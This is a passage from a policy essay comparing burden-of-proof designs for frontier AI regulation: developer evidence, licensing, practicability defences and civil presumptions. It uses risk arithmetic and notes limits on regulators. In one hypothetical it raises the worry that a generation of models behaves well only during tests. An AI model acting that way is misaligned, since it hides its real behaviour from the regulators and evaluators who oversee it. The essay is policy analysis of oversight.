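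If each compliant model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and each model in breach has a 1 in 100 chance, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% under the first rule, 12% under the second and 19% under the third. Compliant models account for about half of the 1% because there are so many of them. A limit on the risk from each model therefore needs a check on the total risk from all models.

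The example also shows why a finding at one stage should not decide the outcome at another. Under the strict rule, the regulator refuses 40 models that it thinks are probably compliant. If a developer released one of them anyway, the developer could be punished for having no licence, but a claimant could not use the refusal to prove that the model was more likely than not in breach.

Besides what the cost formula already assumes, these figures assume that a refused model disappears, although its developer might improve it or release it abroad. They also assume that the reviewers' doubts about different models are unrelated. Suppose all 40 doubtful models raise the same worry, perhaps that models of that generation behave well only during tests. There would then be a 70% chance that none of the 40 was in breach and a 30% chance that all of them were. The average is still 12, but approving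 them all would lead to either no mistakes of this kind or 40 at once. The example also holds the evidence fixed, although some burdens are mainly meant to improve it.

### Four designs compared

There are four main designs. In the first, developers supply evidence, but the regulator bears the burden of persuasion. In the second, a developer whose model crosses a capability trigger needs a licence and has to persuade the regulator to grant it. In the third, a developer can release its model without permission, but in enforcement proceedings it has to prove that a missing safeguard was not reasonably practicable. The fourth works through civil suits, where courts presume facts against a developer that lacks required records.

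| Design | Provability | Regulator capacity | Speed | Fairness | Unlicensed or foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from developers | Filing is easy, but proving danger is hard | High, because the regulator must build each case | No delay before release, but stopping a model may be slow | Light on developers, while the public bears the doubt | Orders can stop local services but cannot recall published weights |
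| Licensing | Good for narrow technical claims, poor for a yearly risk limit at the frontier | High, and needed before release | Slow | Some safe models stay back | The law can block local sales, but rivals abroad carry on |
| Practicability in enforcement | Fairly good if the regulator names the safeguard | Moderate | No delay, but the answer may come too late | Good with clear guidance, poor when experts disagree | Fines need local assets |
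| Civil presumptions | Easy for developers that keep records | Low, once somebody has listed the records | After the harm | Good if the list is clear and short | Claimants need a local defendant, such as an importer |

None of these burdens works well against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a developer cannot observe incidents after release, so requiring it to report them achieves little. A government can still restrict local companies that host the model.

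### Evidence from developers

This design appeals to companies that want to keep control of release decisions, and to people who are not yet convinced that frontier models are very dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint is a mild version, since its evaluator could not stop a release. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft would let the government stop a model if the government met its burden of proof.

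The most likely failure is that the regulator receives good evidence and cannot use it. An earlier House draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by the institute's account, and the centre would have to compete with AI companies for staff, but it would deal with only about five frontier developers. If each released six models a year and the centre spent 1,200 hours on each model, as the FDA did on medical devices, it would need 36,000 hours, or about 20 full-time reviewers. Giving each model ten times as much attention would take 200 reviewers, who would use up the whole budget at $500,000 each. The centre may therefore have enough money to review the files, but it may find it much harder to hire 200 people who can tell whether a file is wrong.

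An early sign of failure would be a growing number of evaluations that the regulator has not finished by the deadline. Another would be that reports list serious unanswered questions about models, but nobody tries to stop any of them from going on sale. The institute suggests matching the regulator's funding to its workload or, when it misses a deadline, granting a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

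### Licensing above a trigger

Miotti and Jayapal favour this approach, and Anthropic has moved some way towards it. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the company's framework of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests, as in aviation. This does not quite require the developer to persuade the government that a model is safe, since a model might neither clearly pass nor fail. "Zero Trust AI Governance", a 2023 proposal by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, comes closer to that requirement. According to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the proposal would require developers to demonstrate that they comply with the rules both before and after release, although it is more concerned with consumer harm and competition than with catastrophe.

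Licensing works only if it covers the right models. Legislators have usually relied on training computation to identify them, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers it a poor and worsening guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Some models also do better when they use more computation after training, which a training threshold ignores. Training computation is also awkward to measure, because a regulator has to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computation that another model used to produce the training data. Developers have a reason to argue for whichever answer keeps them below the threshold.

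A capability trigger would be closer to what matters, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs a licence, and a developer could avoid the licence by testing badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research, but they take no position on what those companies should have to do. A rule could build on their idea by requiring every company above the spending threshold to run specified capability tests, and by treating a model with a missing or inadequate test as having crossed the trigger. The rule could still miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company.

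Few products may go through a strict safety test when an easier route is available. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 medical devices by its quicker route and gave full approval to only 32. These numbers do not prove that companies were evading the stricter test, since many of the cleared devices were presumably quite safe. For AI, early signs of failure would be a cluster of models just below the trigger, or a run of powerful new models that their developers describe as minor updates. Something has probably also gone wrong if the regulator refuses every application for two years, or approves every one.

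Foreign competition weakens the case for refusing doubtful models. In the example of 100 models, suppose that whenever the regulator refuses a model in breach, there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous one. Refusing the 40 doubtful models would then prevent an average of 6 dangerous releases instead of 12, and still hold back 28 compliant models. Refusal would be justified only if wrongful release were at least about 4.7 times as bad as wrongful refusal, up from 2.3. Many people would accept that ratio for catastrophic risk, but refusal gets harder to justify as the chance of a foreign replacement rises.

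### Making developers justify missing safeguards

The third design follows Section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act. None of the AI bills described earlier adopts this design. The Senate negotiators' idea of letting the Commerce Department ask for proof of reasonable steps is similar, but it probably creates only an evidential burden. The design should suit people who want developers to answer for their choices without having to wait for permission, so it is slightly odd that no one has sponsored it.

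The fairest rule would require the regulator to name a safeguard first. For example, the regulator might produce evidence that a developer could have monitored its agents' network traffic, and the developer would then have to prove that the monitoring would have cost grossly more than it was worth. The developer knows its own costs, and it would only have to address one specific safeguard instead of proving that no further precaution was practicable. Fines would be enough in most cases, which would avoid the objections to reversing the burden of proof when a defendant could go to prison.

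Because experts disagree about which safeguards work, developers might settle on the same list of measures and defend each other's omissions as normal practice. If several companies give almost identical reasons for rejecting a safeguard that outside researchers recommend, the regulator should suspect this has happened. It would also be a bad sign if every case followed an injury. Factory inspectors can learn from many small accidents, but an AI regulator that waits for harm may not act until after a catastrophe.

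### Presumptions from missing records

The Product Liability Directive already contains much of the fourth design, but it does not list the records that developers must keep. When a manufacturer is foreign, the directive also lets a claimant sue the company that imported the product into the Union. That is less useful when someone downloads a model and no importer exists.

The rule works best if it requires only a few clearly defined records that are easy to produce, such as the results of required tests, the version of the model tested and the reasons for releasing it. If the list is long, a developer could lose a suit over a trivial gap, or bury a serious warning in thousands of pages. Developers may also send sensitive tests through their lawyers and claim that the results are confidential legal advice. A sudden rise in such claims would be an early sign that the rule is failing, as would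 internal reports that become shorter and blander after the first large verdict.

Even if this design works perfectly, it does little by itself about the largest risks, because a developer still cannot pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Which designs fit together

Requiring developers to file evidence and requiring them to get a license work well together if the capability trigger determines which requirement applies. Below the trigger, developers would file evidence, and the regulator would have to justify stopping them. Above it, developers would have to persuade the regulator before release, on narrow technical claims of the kind they can already prove.

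More testing can do more good than moving the burden. In the example, suppose the regulator sends back the 40 models that it is 70% confident are compliant. After more tests, it is 96% confident about 25 of them and about 27% confident about the other 15. If developers must still persuade the regulator to 95% confidence, a total of 75 models now pass, with an expected 1.5 breaches, and the regulator refuses about 6 compliant models instead of 30. The persuasive burden also gives developers a reason to run the extra tests. For the most capable models, however, it is doubtful at present that any test could raise confidence that far.

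Civil presumptions can work with either design, because courts can also use the regulator's list of required records to decide when a presumption applies. The presumptions should cover both licensed and unlicensed developers. Otherwise, a developer could become harder to sue by ignoring the licensing law.

Licensing and the practicability rule can conflict. A regulator could approve a model without a certain safeguard and then fine its developer for leaving it out, which would be unfair. The licence should therefore record which safeguards the regulator considered and why it did not require them, and the developer should not be fined for omitting those safeguards until new evidence appears. Once it does, the developer would have to act without waiting for the regulator. Drug companies already have a similar duty. At least 20 similar amputations had occurred by the time Levine was injured,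 and the U.S. Supreme Court thought the manufacturer could have analysed them and strengthened its warning.

Some combinations are worth avoiding. One is giving licensed developers a complete defence while approving models on the balance of probabilities. In the example, this would protect the developers of 12 or 13 models in breach from claims by the people those models hurt. Another is requiring developers to report every flaw while allowing unlimited use of the reports in criminal trials, because the developers whose models had the most flaws would have the strongest reason not to look for them.

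The order in which these rules take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal tests and reviewers are ready, neither system will work in the meantime. Duties to keep records and run existing tests could start almost at once, while state laws remain in force. Licensing needs more preparation, but if it begins only when the regulator declares itself ready, it may never begin. A fixed starting date would avoid that, but it would hold back every model above the trigger if the tests are late.
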